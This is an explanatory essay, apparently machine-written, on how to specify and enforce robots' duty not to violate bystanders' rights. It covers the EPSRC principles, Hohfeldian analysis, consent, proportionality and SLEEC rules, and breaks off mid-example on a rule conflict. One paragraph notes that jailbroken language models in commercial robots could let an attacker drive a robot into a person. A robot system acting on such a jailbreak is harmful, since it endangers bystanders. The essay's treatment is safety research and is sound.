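# Specifying and enforcing robots' duty not to violate the rights of people nearby

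## The requirement and the people it protects

Robots deliver meals along pavements, carry passengers through city traffic, patrol as security guards, clean floors in private houses and help in homes for the elderly. In all these places they move and use sensors around people who did not buy them and never agreed to meet them. Those people have rights, which the robots' builders and operators have a duty not to violate. Specifying that duty means writing it down precisely enough that an engineer can build to it and a tester can tell whether the robot meets it. Enforcing it means making sure that the robot keeps to it once it is in use. The subject draws on robotics, moral philosophy and human rights law.

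A short British text states the requirement most plainly. In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds research in the UK, and its sister council for the arts and humanities held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. The group produced five rules for those who design, build and use robots. The EPSRC put the rules online in 2011, and *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) brought them into print with only minor corrections.

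### The second EPSRC principle

The second of the five rules begins with a statement of fact, "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." It then requires people to design and operate robots to comply, "as far as is practicable", with existing laws and with "fundamental rights & freedoms, including privacy". The drafters also wrote a looser version of each rule for general readers. For this rule, that version keeps existing law and privacy but omits the qualification about practicability and the reference to fundamental rights.

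In their commentary, Boden and colleagues assume that hardly anyone sets out to build a robot that breaks the law. They expect problems to come from good engineering, because designers are not lawyers and a robot that does its task as well as possible may conflict with protective laws and human rights standards. Their example is a care robot that collects information about a vulnerable person day and night and sends it to a hospital. This has a real medical benefit, but the person also has a right to privacy and a right to control their own life, which includes refusing treatment. They therefore call for a time limit on stored data, and they mention the off-switch as something a designer can provide. If a robot's actions do break the law, they hold one or more people legally and morally responsible.

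The fourteen authors came from a law school, a philosophy department, a school of performance and a robotics company, as well as from engineering and computer science. One of them, Bryson (2016), writes in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that nobody had asked the group for a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time and spent much of the last day writing one. The research council worried that the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. Bryson also explains that the rule singles out privacy because a robot in a family's home has access to speech, written text and the household's daily schedule. The family may come to treat the robot as a pet and forget that it can transmit everything it picks up.

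The rules do not have the force of law, and their drafters called them a living document. British Standard BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, incorporates them. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, report that participants at a 2016 workshop in Sheffield reviewed the rules, adopted nine of fourteen proposed amendments, and agreed unanimously that the rules needed a thorough and inclusive revision.

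### How it differs from Asimov's First Law

The most familiar rules for robots come from fiction. Under Isaac Asimov's First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Bryson reports that the drafters meant their first three principles to correct Asimov's three laws, so strictly the second principle corrects his Second Law, on obeying orders. The First Law is still the more useful comparison because it is the one that covers people who happen to be near a robot.

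The two differ first in whom they bind. Asimov's laws address the machine. Boden and colleagues reject this partly because no robot could know all the ways a human might come to harm, but mainly because the people who design and use robots "must be the actual subjects of any law". (Philosophers still dispute whether a machine could owe a duty to anyone.) Robin Murphy and David Woods, two American researchers, had taken much the same position in 2009. Their first law of responsible robotics, which Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019) reprints, forbids a human to deploy a robot unless the people and the robot, as one working system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Their second law does address the robot, which must respond to humans "as appropriate for their roles".

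The two rules also protect different things. A robot that films someone undressing plainly breaches their privacy, but it causes no injury, so it breaks the First Law only if the word "harm" is stretched. The First Law also goes further than a right does, because its second half requires a robot to prevent harm whatever the person at risk wants. If the drafters' care robot followed that clause, it would have to step in when a patient refused medicine, because the patient would otherwise come to harm through its inaction. Under the second principle, the refusal counts because the right belongs to the patient.

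The First Law is also stricter than the second principle. It has no exceptions and outranks the other two laws, while the second principle requires robots to comply with laws and rights only as far as is practicable. In *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2017) points out that nobody can normally promise to obey the law only that far, so the phrase needs to be explained or deleted. He also objects to putting laws and rights "in one bag", because readers may then mistake a legal requirement for a matter of choice, and cannot see which demands go beyond the law.

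Müller is right about the laws. "Practicable" can still make sense for the rights, because a designer can honour some of them to a greater or lesser degree. A camera can record less or blur faces, and the company can delete footage sooner. Somebody has to decide how far to go, but "practicable" is a poor word for that decision because it suggests that cost and effort settle the matter, while the commentary describes balancing a benefit against a right. The IEEE, the engineers' professional body, did not include this qualification in 2019. Its first general principle, also in the Robohub list, is that people shall create and operate autonomous systems to "respect, promote, and protect internationally recognized human rights". The wording is stricter, but it is no more help to an engineer who has to choose how many hours of video to keep.

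### Users, operators and bystanders

*A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition of a robot from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO): a powered mechanism, programmable in two or more axes, that moves within its environment to perform tasks with a degree of autonomy. Autonomy here means only that the robot can do the task from its own sensing and current state, without a human stepping in. The definition excludes chatbots and voice assistants because they have no moving body, and 3D printers because they follow their instructions without regard to their surroundings.

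A user is the person whom the robot serves or who gives it its task. An operator is the person or company that runs the robot and can stop it. A bystander is a person within reach of the robot's body or sensors who is neither its user nor its operator. When a robot brings someone's dinner, the customer is the user, the delivery company is the operator, and everyone it passes on the way is a bystander. A woman at a first-floor window may be a bystander too, because she can be in view of the robot's cameras. A person's role depends on the encounter, so the same customer is a bystander to the robot that brings the neighbour's dinner.

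Bystanders need separate treatment because the usual ways of making a risky machine acceptable do not cover them. Users can at least refuse the terms of service, but bystanders have not agreed to anything. Araiza-Illan and colleagues list practical ways of obtaining consent among the unsolved problems of robots that track people, and they note that these robots track bystanders as well as whoever deployed them.

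Unlike a factory, which can train the people who work beside its robots, a city cannot train everyone on its pavements. In the same authors' example of a pizza delivery robot, these people include children on their own, people with pushchairs and people with mobility problems. Without training, people may also find it harder to predict what a robot will do. Araiza-Illan and colleagues describe a robot as predictable when its plan matches what an observer expects, given its goal, but a passer-by seldom knows where a delivery robot is heading or whether it is about to turn.

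A bystander also cannot easily tell what a robot senses. According to Araiza-Illan and colleagues, people who own robot vacuum cleaners may not realise that the machines collect data in their homes, and a stranger on the pavement has even less information. Robots are harder to avoid than apps, which people can uninstall, because a robot takes up room in a shared space even when switched off.

The EPSRC principles have no term for bystanders. The fourth rule protects vulnerable users, and only the fifth comes close to addressing the bystander's position. It says that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot, and its commentary proposes a register like the one for cars, so that people harmed by a robot would know where to start. Bryson compares the case to finding that a car has smashed into your house. Even if the car is empty, you can trace it by its number plates.

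### The rights a robot can touch

Araiza-Illan and colleagues suggest that designers respect people's rights to dignity, autonomy, privacy and safety. For a passerby, autonomy mostly means being able to get where they are going. A bystander's rights should also include equal treatment, which the roadmap places under the value of fairness. The evidence behind these five rights is uneven.

Life and bodily integrity come first, because a robot has mass and moves. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical group of robots that get caught in a jam and run people over while trying to free themselves. The paper also describes a deliberate version of this harm, and there is more evidence that it could happen. Researchers have shown that commercially available robots, including four-legged ones, are vulnerable to jailbreaks because of the language models in their software.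 Jailbreaks are inputs that get round a model's safety rules, and an attacker could use one to send a robot into a person. Safety standards deal mainly with ordinary accidents, by setting limits on distance and force.

The roadmap cites a real privacy violation in which a robot vacuum cleaner recorded a person using the bathroom and people at the robot company spread the footage on social media. Perlo and colleagues expect worse from robots than from security cameras because a robot can move around and observe people's behaviour with several kinds of sensor, while a fixed camera watches one spot.

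Perlo and colleagues illustrate equal treatment only with a hypothetical case, in which a peacekeeping humanoid discriminates by skin colour and injures an innocent passer-by. A more everyday example would be a robot that detects some pedestrians later than others and so gives them less room. A robot could obstruct free passage without touching anyone, for example by stopping across a narrow pavement and preventing someone in a wheelchair from getting home.

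Dignity, which the roadmap explains as the inherent worth of everyone a robot may affect, is the hardest of the five to define. The clearest example in Boden and colleagues involves a user rather than a bystander. The owner of a companion toy has grown attached to it, and the manufacturer then claims that the toy has needs that cost money. Nobody is hurt and no private information is revealed, but the company profits from a lonely person's affection. Most of these rights also appear in human rights treaties, which primarily bind states.

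### Where robots met the public in late 2026

Robots on pavements caused the most argument. In October 2026 the British campaign group Living Streets called for an outright ban on delivery robots on UK pavements, citing YouGov polling in support, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). London, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham were among the places with trials. In Philadelphia, Avride had run delivery robots for Uber Eats since March and was about to add Grubhub orders.

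Political debate about these robots is often about jobs, revenue or data rather than the people they pass. A bill introduced in Philadelphia's council in late October would tax robot deliveries at 5% of the cost or 50 cents, whichever is greater. PhillyVoice's *Philly considers new tax on Uber Eats robots and Waymo driverless taxis* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor telling the council that the point was to keep his neighbours' jobs. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) describes cities that hope to use revenue and data from the robots to make pavements more accessible. *Attacks, tip-overs and traffic incidents reported involving food-delivery robots in U.S. cities* (Myers, 2026), a brief summary of a Fox News report, mentions concerns about pedestrian access, collisions and privacy, as well as robots that people had kicked or tipped over, but gives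 no counts.

Mass Transit's *MN: St. Paul seeks study of autonomous vehicles like Waymo* (2026) reports that driverless taxis were present in at least 15 US metropolitan areas. St. Paul's council voted 7–0 for a study before any such service starts there. Its questions cover effects on pedestrians and cyclists, disability access, data storage and public reporting, which are largely bystanders' interests.

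Robot use is more uneven indoors. Perlo and colleagues report that robots already work in care homes for the elderly. Humanoids for the home were at an earlier stage when Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025. Robots had shown they could unpack groceries with little prior context, but developers were only slowly pairing the newest models with hardware good enough to use them. Robot vacuum cleaners are still a better example of how robots affect privacy at home. Guests and visiting children are bystanders to them, just as pedestrians are to delivery robots.

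### A delivery robot on a narrow pavement

All of these demands apply in the following hypothetical case, whose figures are invented. A delivery robot weighs 40 kg with its load, is 0.6 m wide and drives at up to 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. It has cameras on all sides and a radio link through which an employee of the delivery company can watch the video and take control. It is travelling along a pavement 1.8 m wide, with a wall on one side and a kerb and traffic on the other.

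Three people come towards the robot: an adult on foot, a child of six, and a wheelchair user whose chair is 0.7 m wide. The company is the operator, the customer waiting for the parcel is the user, and all three people on the pavement are bystanders. The adult can step aside but will still be in the cameras' view. The child may run up to the robot without warning, and is too young for a nod or a "yes" to count as consent. The wheelchair user cannot step off the kerb, so they can get past only if the robot leaves enough of the pavement free.

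If the robot stops where it is, it injures nobody and does not violate Asimov's First Law, but the cameras keep filming all three people and the wheelchair user may be stuck.

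## What it means to hold a right against a robot

People use the word "right" for different things. The adult on the pavement might say he has rights to be safe from the delivery robot, to walk past it, to sell the company his picture, and to ignore any notice the company prints on the lid. An engineer can work out what the robot must do directly from only the first of these, the right to safety.

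### Hohfeld's four pairs

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld separated these meanings in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913) and arranged them in four pairs. Each pair describes a single relation between two parties from each party's side. Later writers usually say "claim" where he wrote "right", and "no-claim" where he wrote "no-right".

| The bystander has | The company has | On the pavement |
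|---|---|---|
| a claim | a duty | The company must keep its robot from running into the adult. |
| a privilege | no claim | The adult may walk straight on, and the company cannot complain that he failed to step aside. |
| a power | a liability | The adult can let the company publish his picture, which ends its duty not to. |
| an immunity | a disability | The company cannot end its duty to the adult by printing a notice on the robot. |

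"Liability" here means only that someone else can change your position. It has nothing to do with paying damages.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*, X has a claim-right that Y perform some action if and only if Y has a duty to X to perform it. Refraining counts as an action. The duty is directed, meaning Y owes it to X in particular and wrongs X by breaking it. To show why this matters, the philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a legal system whose duties are just but are not owed to the people they benefit. If the delivery company owed careful driving only to the city that licensed it, an injured pedestrian could report the accident but could not demand anything on his own account.

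A privilege is only the absence of a duty. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but do not promise to let him. He wrongs nobody if he eats it, and they do not wrong him if they hold on to the dish. Similarly, the adult has a privilege to walk along the pavement and does nothing wrong by being there, but it does not follow that the robot has to make way. Hohfeld criticised the English judge Lord Lindley for making this kind of inference, from a liberty to a general duty not to interfere with it. A city permit likewise gives the company a privilege to drive the robot there, but no claim that pedestrians step aside.

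Where someone lacks a specific claim, other claims usually provide most of the protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with no specific legal claim to walk on a public street, who can mostly do so in peace because the law forbids assault, battery, harassment and false imprisonment. These prohibitions protect the adult well but do less for the wheelchair user, since a robot parked across the pavement touches nobody and a person who can turn back is hardly imprisoned. Whoever specifies the robot therefore has to list free passage as a separate claim.

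Powers and immunities concern changes to the other positions. The adult exercises a power when he releases the company from a duty. His immunity means the company cannot release itself, so it cannot end his claims just by announcing that they are over.

### A claim-right as a formula

Alan Gewirth, an American moral philosopher, argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept, on pain of self-contradiction, that every such agent has a claim-right to freedom and well-being. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, rebuilt his argument in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. To do so they had to define a claim-right exactly:

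$$\text{RightTo}\; a\; \varphi \;\equiv\; \mathbf{O}_i\,(\forall b.\; \neg\, \text{InterferesWith}\; b\; (\varphi\, a))$$

From left to right:

- $a$ is the right-holder, say the wheelchair user.
- $\varphi$ is a property that an individual can have, such as getting past the robot, and $\varphi\, a$ is the statement that $a$ has it.
- $\equiv$ means "is by definition the same as".
- $\mathbf{O}_i$ means "it ought to be the case that". The subscript marks what Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call an ideal obligation. It applies only where failure is possible, so nobody can have a duty to bring about the inevitable.
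- $\forall b$ means "for every individual $b$", and $\neg$ means "not".
- $\text{InterferesWith}\; b\; (\varphi\, a)$ means that $b$ interferes with $a$'s having the property.

The wheelchair user has a right to get past exactly when it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with their getting past.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to repair Gewirth's argument before a computer could check it. They added premises about goodness and interference that he had relied on but never stated, and they replaced the principle that "ought" implies "can" with a version on which anyone who ought to do something also ought to be able to do it. An ordinary laptop checks the whole proof in under a second.

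A checked proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises, and the premise about interference would cause problems on a pavement. Under this premise, someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state is not possible. If a fallen tree blocks the wheelchair user's way, it follows that some individual is interfering with them. But if a robot holds the wheelchair user up for ten minutes and getting past remains possible, nobody has interfered. An engineer would need a definition that allows for degrees of interference.

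The definition also does not assign the duty to anyone in particular. It covers every individual $b$ but leaves "individual" undefined, so $b$ could be the company, a passing cyclist or the robot.

### One right, several positions

Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, name both parties inside the symbol for obligation. In their notation $O_{c \to a}$ means that $c$ has a duty towards $a$, $E_c$ that $c$ sees to it that something is so, $K_b$ that $b$ knows something, and $\Diamond$ that something is possible. Let $\varphi$ be a piece of information, for example that the adult visited a clinic on Tuesday. The claim at the centre of their analysis is then:

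$$O_{c \to a}\; E_c\; \Diamond E_a\; \neg \Diamond K_b\, \varphi$$

The company ($c$) owes it to the adult ($a$) to ensure that he can prevent another person ($b$) from knowing about the visit, so it must give him control over who has access. In the full version, the state also owes it to the adult to impose this duty on the company.

Markovich and colleagues find several other positions inside "the right to privacy":

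- Freedom: the adult has no duty to let anyone know about the clinic.
- Immunity: nobody else can impose such a duty on him.
- Power: if someone unavoidably has access to the information, he can forbid them to pass it on.
- Transparency: whoever controls the system must let him know whether others have access.
- Enforcement: if the company breaks its duty, a court owes it to him to make the company comply.

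The power to forbid passing information on suits the delivery robot particularly well. Markovich and colleagues have in mind a helper or servant who cannot avoid witnessing private matters, and the robot likewise has to see the adult to avoid hitting him. He would give up his own safety if he demanded that it see nothing, but he loses nothing by demanding that it not share the footage. Each position requires the engineer to build something different, such as a way to delete footage, a visible sign of who is watching, or a log that a court can trust. An engineer told only to "respect privacy" could build any one of these and think the work was finished.

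Markovich and colleagues leave context out of their formulas and postpone exceptions to later work, though both matter on a pavement. They also use the standard logic of knowledge, in which nobody can know what is false. If the company's software wrongly matches the adult's face to a shoplifter's, the company does not count as knowing that he is a shoplifter, so a ban on knowing things about him does not cover the mistake.

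### Who owes the duty

A passer-by does not need a contract with the delivery company to have a claim to bodily safety. Markovich and colleagues take from Hohfeld's later work the idea of a multital right, which is a set of matching claims, one against each other person. A landowner, for example, can require anyone else to keep off the land. In the same way, the passer-by's claim holds against everyone who might run into him. It is less clear whether it also holds against the robot.

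Boden and colleagues thought a robot could not itself owe this duty, since they made humans the only responsible agents. Bryson explains that they were worried a company or a government could escape blame by presenting the robot as the responsible party, because people so readily see a person in a machine. She wants a manufacturer to answer for a robot exactly as it would for a car or a power tool. A more basic reason to agree with her is that someone who breaks a duty has to be able to answer for it, and a robot can't, because it has no money to pay damages and switching it off punishes only its owner.

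The comparison with a power tool is weaker when nobody is holding the tool. When the child runs at the robot, no person decides whether it brakes. The manufacturer chose the brakes, the company chose the route, and the employee on the radio link may be watching another robot's video. Müller accepts that a user, a seller and a manufacturer can all be responsible at once. He suspects that existing law can cope, because robots are not the first products to go wrong in ways that make it hard to find one liable person. That is a fair answer about compensation after harm, but it does not explain how the company keeps its duty in the half-second when only the robot can act.

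In *Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots*, Leenes and Lucivero (2015) distinguish the three kinds of regulation named in the title and argue that designers and regulators must find ways to make a robot's behaviour comply with legal norms. They call this regulation by design. Their examples include an automated car that has to observe traffic rules and a hospital robot that should not interrupt a mourning family.

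Building a norm into a machine does not give the machine a duty, any more than a speed limiter gives one to a lorry. It is a way for the company to carry out its own duty. The notation of Markovich and colleagues can express this if $r$ stands for the robot:

$$O_{c \to a}\; E_c\; E_r\; \neg\text{Contact}$$

The company owes the bystander a duty to make sure that the robot prevents contact. The robot acts but has no obligation of its own. Understood this way, regulation by design is compatible with Bryson's view, but it works better for some norms than for others. A speed limit is already a number, whereas a hospital robot would have to recognise grief, and a designer's mistake about what grief looks like would be repeated in every hospital that bought the robot.

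Sometimes a person has a right before anyone has the matching duty. The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick gave the example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of children who have a right to a share of an estate before a court has appointed an executor. A robot could create the same situation if its operator went out of business and left it on the pavement. A wheelchair user would still have a right to get past, but nobody would have a duty to move the robot until someone took charge of it.

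Müller wants to keep law and ethics apart because they are logically independent, so an act can be legal but unethical, or ethical but illegal. The separation is also useful in a specification. Suppose, with invented figures, that the law caps pavement robots at 6 km/h and the company has decided for ethical reasons to slow them to 3 km/h near children. An engineer who later wants faster deliveries can ask the company to reconsider the lower limit, but must leave the legal cap alone. The robot does not need the distinction, since it will brake the same way for either reason. Human rights are harder to sort than Müller's advice suggests, because the same right to privacy appears in both moral arguments and statutes. A practical solution is to record whether each requirement comes from law, ethics or both.

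### Not violating a right and protecting it

A claim can require someone to act or to refrain from acting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, legal systems that prize personal liberty tend to give people claims to non-interference against everyone, but claims to help only against particular people, such as the other party to a contract. A duty to help restricts a person more than a duty to refrain, because it rules out everything incompatible with helping. Laws that require strangers to rescue one another are an exception to this pattern. Under the usual pattern, the delivery company must not let its robot hit the child, but it does not have to protect the child from traffic.

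A robot sometimes has to act to avoid harming someone. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s has to brake to avoid hitting the child, and a robot that has stopped in front of the wheelchair user has to move. Both actions fall under the duty not to violate rights, because the harm would come from the robot's own motion or position.

Suppose instead that the child runs towards the kerb and the robot could block the way. Doing so might save the child's life, but it would be protection, which a duty not to violate rights does not require. A duty to protect, like the second half of Asimov's First Law, would have the robot override people for their own good, and sometimes the child will only have been running to a parent. The narrower duty is also easier to test, because a tester can list every contact, recording and obstruction the robot caused, but not all the harm it might have prevented.

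### Rights as constraints and rights as weights

A robot's planning software compares possible actions and picks one. Rights can enter that comparison as weights or as constraints, and the two can lead to different choices. In an example with invented numbers, a robot on a crowded pavement can either nudge an adult aside or wait ten minutes for a gap. The company has set a penalty of 1 point for each minute of delay and 8 points for a light push. If the robot only weighs penalties, it pushes, because waiting would add 10 points, whereas a constraint against pushing would make it wait.

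If the adult's right is a weight, the software adds up the penalties for each option. Pushing scores 8 and waiting scores 10, so the robot pushes. If his right is a constraint, the software first discards every option that involves pushing someone and then compares the rest, so the robot waits. The philosopher Robert Nozick called rights that work this way side constraints. If the delay were only seven minutes, the robot would wait under either method, so a tester who tried only short delays would never notice the difference.

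Raising the penalty for a push to 100 points still leaves it a weight rather than a constraint, because the robot will push people once the delay exceeds an hour and forty minutes. A company that adds up the lost minutes of many customers could reach that total on an ordinary evening.

The main difficulty with constraints is risk. Any moving robot has some chance of touching someone, so a ban on every chance of contact would keep it in the depot. Somebody has to set a tolerable probability, which still means weighing deliveries against injuries. But they do this once, in advance, and the robot cannot change the limit because a delivery is running late.

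A constraint may also forbid an act that would prevent greater harm. If shoving the adult would stop a runaway trolley from hitting two other people, a constraint would still forbid the shove, even though fewer people would be hurt. Philosophers disagree about what a person should do in such a case, but a company has good reason not to build a robot that shoves people whenever it predicts that doing so will reduce injuries.

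### Absolute rights, qualified rights and proportionality

Some legal rights are absolute, meaning they allow no exceptions. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for instance, forbids torture outright. Other rights, typically including privacy, are qualified, meaning the law allows limits on them for certain purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Article 29 of the Declaration permits limits that secure the rights of others, public order and the general welfare.

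Whoever limits a qualified right must justify the limit, and many courts examine the justification with a proportionality test. Courts developed the test mainly to review what governments do, but a company can apply it to its own designs. The UK Supreme Court set out a version with four questions in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* in 2013. Suppose the delivery company plans to keep all its robots' video for 30 days (an invented figure) to settle disputes about collisions.

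1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right? Finding out who caused an injury is.
2. Does the measure help to achieve the aim? Video of a collision does, though most of the 30 days' footage shows no collision at all.
3. Would a less intrusive measure do the job without seriously weakening the aim? The robot could keep only the half-minute before and after any contact or emergency stop. That would settle nearly every dispute, so the 30-day plan fails here.
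4. Does the benefit outweigh the harm to the people affected? The company now has to ask this about the short clips. The answer is probably yes for a street scene, and less clear if the camera has also caught someone at a bedroom window.

The order of the questions protects the bystander, because the company cannot save the 30-day plan by promising larger benefits. The plan fails before anyone compares the value of the footage with the value of privacy. Only the last question resembles the planner's weighted sum, and courts have no points system for answering it.

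A robot could not work through these questions while a child is running towards it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between a right as a reason, which someone still has to weigh against other reasons, and a right as the outcome of that weighing. An outcome gives people guidance and spares them from having the same argument in every similar case. The company's designers should therefore treat privacy as a reason when they apply the proportionality test, and give the robot only the outcome, such as an instruction to delete video after 30 seconds unless there has been contact. Such a rule will sometimes be wrong in cases the designers did not foresee, so rules for robots need exceptions.

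### Consent as a waiver

A right-holder can also release someone from a duty, most familiarly by giving consent. This is a waiver, which in Hohfeld's terms is the use of a power. In *When Exceptions are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) use tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as battery and trespass, to distinguish several kinds of consent that a robot might rely on.

Actual consent is a person's own willingness, whether they state it or others infer it from their conduct. Apparent consent exists when a person is unwilling but the other party reasonably believes they are willing, as when someone shakes hands with a business partner who secretly dislikes being touched. Presumed consent applies when a person has not consented but would have if asked. Examples are pushing a child out of the path of a car and tapping a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions. Constructive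 consent is the rarest kind and overrides open objections, as when a police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident.

On this account, actual consent is a state of mind, so a delivery company could treat walking past its robot only as evidence of actual consent to filming, not as the consent itself. Hohfeld similarly distinguished an operative fact, which itself changes a legal relation, from an evidential fact, which only supports an inference to some other fact.

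Walking past a robot is weak evidence that someone is willing to be filmed, because people do it whether or not they mind the cameras, for example to get to work. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of people who approach the robot are willing to be filmed. 95% of the willing walk past it, as do 90% of the unwilling, perhaps because crossing the road is a nuisance. Out of 1,000 people, 285 willing and 630 unwilling ones walk past. The willing make up 31% of those who pass, compared with 30% of the whole group, so the company learns almost nothing about whether someone is willing by seeing them walk past.

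Even someone who willingly permits one act has not necessarily permitted others. Sarathy and colleagues describe a diner who holds out his arms so that the head waiter can take his coat, and who would be astonished if the waiter then searched him. Similarly, someone who is content for a robot to see them has not agreed to let the company store the video or show it to anyone. Consent can come with conditions, and people can withdraw it at any time, so an adult who has agreed to filming needs some way of telling the robot to stop. Consent must also be voluntary, and the wheelchair user whose only way home passes the cameras has not voluntarily consented to being filmed.

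The company might claim apparent consent based on custom, just as people in a busy restaurant accept that others will bump into them. People on a pavement customarily accept being seen by strangers, but it is much harder to argue that they accept being recorded by a passing machine. If that did become customary, the company would be relying on a habit that its own robots had created. Presumed consent is no easier to establish. Sarathy and colleagues say that anyone relying on it must justify the contact, for example by showing that it was minor and customary.

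Whether the child, who cannot consent, has rights against the company depends on what rights are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main theories. On the will theory, rights give their holders control over other people's duties, including the power to waive them, so a six-year-old who cannot waive anything would seem to have no rights against the company. On the interest theory, in the philosopher Joseph Raz's version, a person has a right when some aspect of their well-being is reason enough to put someone else under a duty. The child's interest in not being knocked down clearly meets that condition. A specification for pavement robots should follow the interest theory here and require the robot to keep clear of the child even if the child says it need not.

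## Turning a right into rules and checking them

To build a robot that respects the child's claim not to be knocked down, an engineer has to know what the robot must detect, what it must do next and how quickly. A group of lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists, many of them at the University of York, has developed a method for answering these questions. The method produces rules of the form "when X then Y unless Z", called SLEEC rules after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they are based on.

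Townsend, Paterson and colleagues proposed the method in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (2022) and illustrated it with a robot that helps people dress at home. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues describe the current version, which also covers checking the rules with software and building them into the robot.

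### From a principle to a rule

The method has six steps:

1. List what the robot can sense and do. Some capabilities raise a problem, as a camera does for the privacy of people nearby. Norms can also call for new capabilities, since a robot that can tell when someone is unwell should be able to call for help.
2. Choose the principles that matter for the job. Townsend and colleagues begin with seven moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and not harming others. They add principles such as autonomy and privacy from laws, professional codes and local customs, and do not rank any of them in advance.
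3. Find proxies. A proxy is something a robot can detect or do that stands in for an abstract value. Spoken assent can stand in for autonomy, for example, if the robot has voice recognition.
4. Write a simple rule for each proxy, ask where obeying it could do harm, and add exceptions.
5. Check the rules for conflicts and other faults with software, and repair them together with the people who wrote them.
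6. Build the rules into the robot and check that its design obeys them. Software can also apply the rules while the robot runs, as in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026).

Writing the exceptions takes the most judgement. Townsend and colleagues start from the user's autonomy and write a rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. If the user is undressed, this would expose them to the street, so under an exception the robot keeps the curtains shut and explains why. A refusal might upset the user badly, so under a second exception the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed. The people consulted weigh autonomy, privacy and the prevention of harm as they write, and the robot is given only the resulting rules. The second exception is open to question, because a person in great distress may be in no state to decide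 whether the neighbours should see them undressed.

Nobody can list every exception to a rule. Townsend and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they advise refining the rules only until further changes add nothing relevant. Calinescu and colleagues still consider it an open problem to determine when a rule set is sufficient.

A team may have to go back to an earlier step, for instance to remove a camera or add a sensor. If it cannot find a workable combination of capabilities and rules, it should stop. According to Calinescu and colleagues, this can happen because the people consulted cannot agree, because the rules need a capability that is too expensive or does not exist, or because the robot is no longer useful without the capabilities the team has removed. They count cancelling the project in such cases as a good result.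 A company that has already paid for the robot has a strong reason to disagree, so somebody outside the project should have the power to cancel it.

### The grammar of a rule

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, define the language in which experts write the rules. They developed it with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who preferred "unless" to the "if-then-else" of ordinary programming because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read. In simplified form, with optional parts in square brackets, a rule looks like this:

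```
Name  when Event [and condition] then [not] Event [within time]
        unless condition [then response]
```

- The event after "when" is the trigger, such as a smoke alarm or a spoken request.
- A condition tests one or more measures. A measure is a value the robot can look up whenever it needs to, such as whether a person is nearby. By convention, events begin with a capital letter and measures with a small one.
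- The event after "then" is the response, which must happen or, with "not", must not happen. A ban always needs a time limit, because without one it would disable the action for good.
- The "unless" part is the defeater, which cancels the response or replaces it with another. If several defeaters apply at once, the last one counts.
- An optional "otherwise" gives a fallback for a response that misses its deadline.

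Getir Yaman and colleagues use a firefighting drone as their main example, and one of its rules concerns bystanders:

```
Rule4  when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
         unless personNearby then GoHome
         unless temperature > 35
```

The rule requires the drone to sound an alarm when its camera starts. If someone is nearby, the drone must fly home instead, because a loud alarm close to a person would be antisocial. If the air is hotter than 35 °C, the rule requires neither, and the drone may film whoever is there. The rule's writers treat the heat as a sign of a nearby fire, which they think matters more than a bystander's privacy.

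Rule writers should always include a deadline for a response. Getir Yaman and colleagues let a response without one happen at any later time, but *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the language in which it must happen immediately.

### A fall, a smoke alarm and a refusal

The robot in the Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction (ALMI) project supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It helps them cook a simple pasta dish, and it calls emergency support after a fall or in a fire. Calinescu and colleagues print three of its rules, which in ordinary words are:

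- R1: At a scheduled meal time, the robot tells the person within 10 minutes. If they are busy, it reminds them later instead.
- R2: If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls emergency support within two minutes.
- R3: If the person is lying on the floor, the robot calls emergency support within four minutes. If they do not assent to a call, it must not make one for four minutes.

The second sentence of R3 is its defeater, which protects the person's autonomy and uses assent as the proxy.

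R2 and R3 can conflict. Suppose the person falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds $s$ minutes later. R2 requires a call by minute $s + 2$, but R3 forbids one until minute 4. The robot cannot obey both rules if

$$s + 2 \le 4, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad s \le 2.$$

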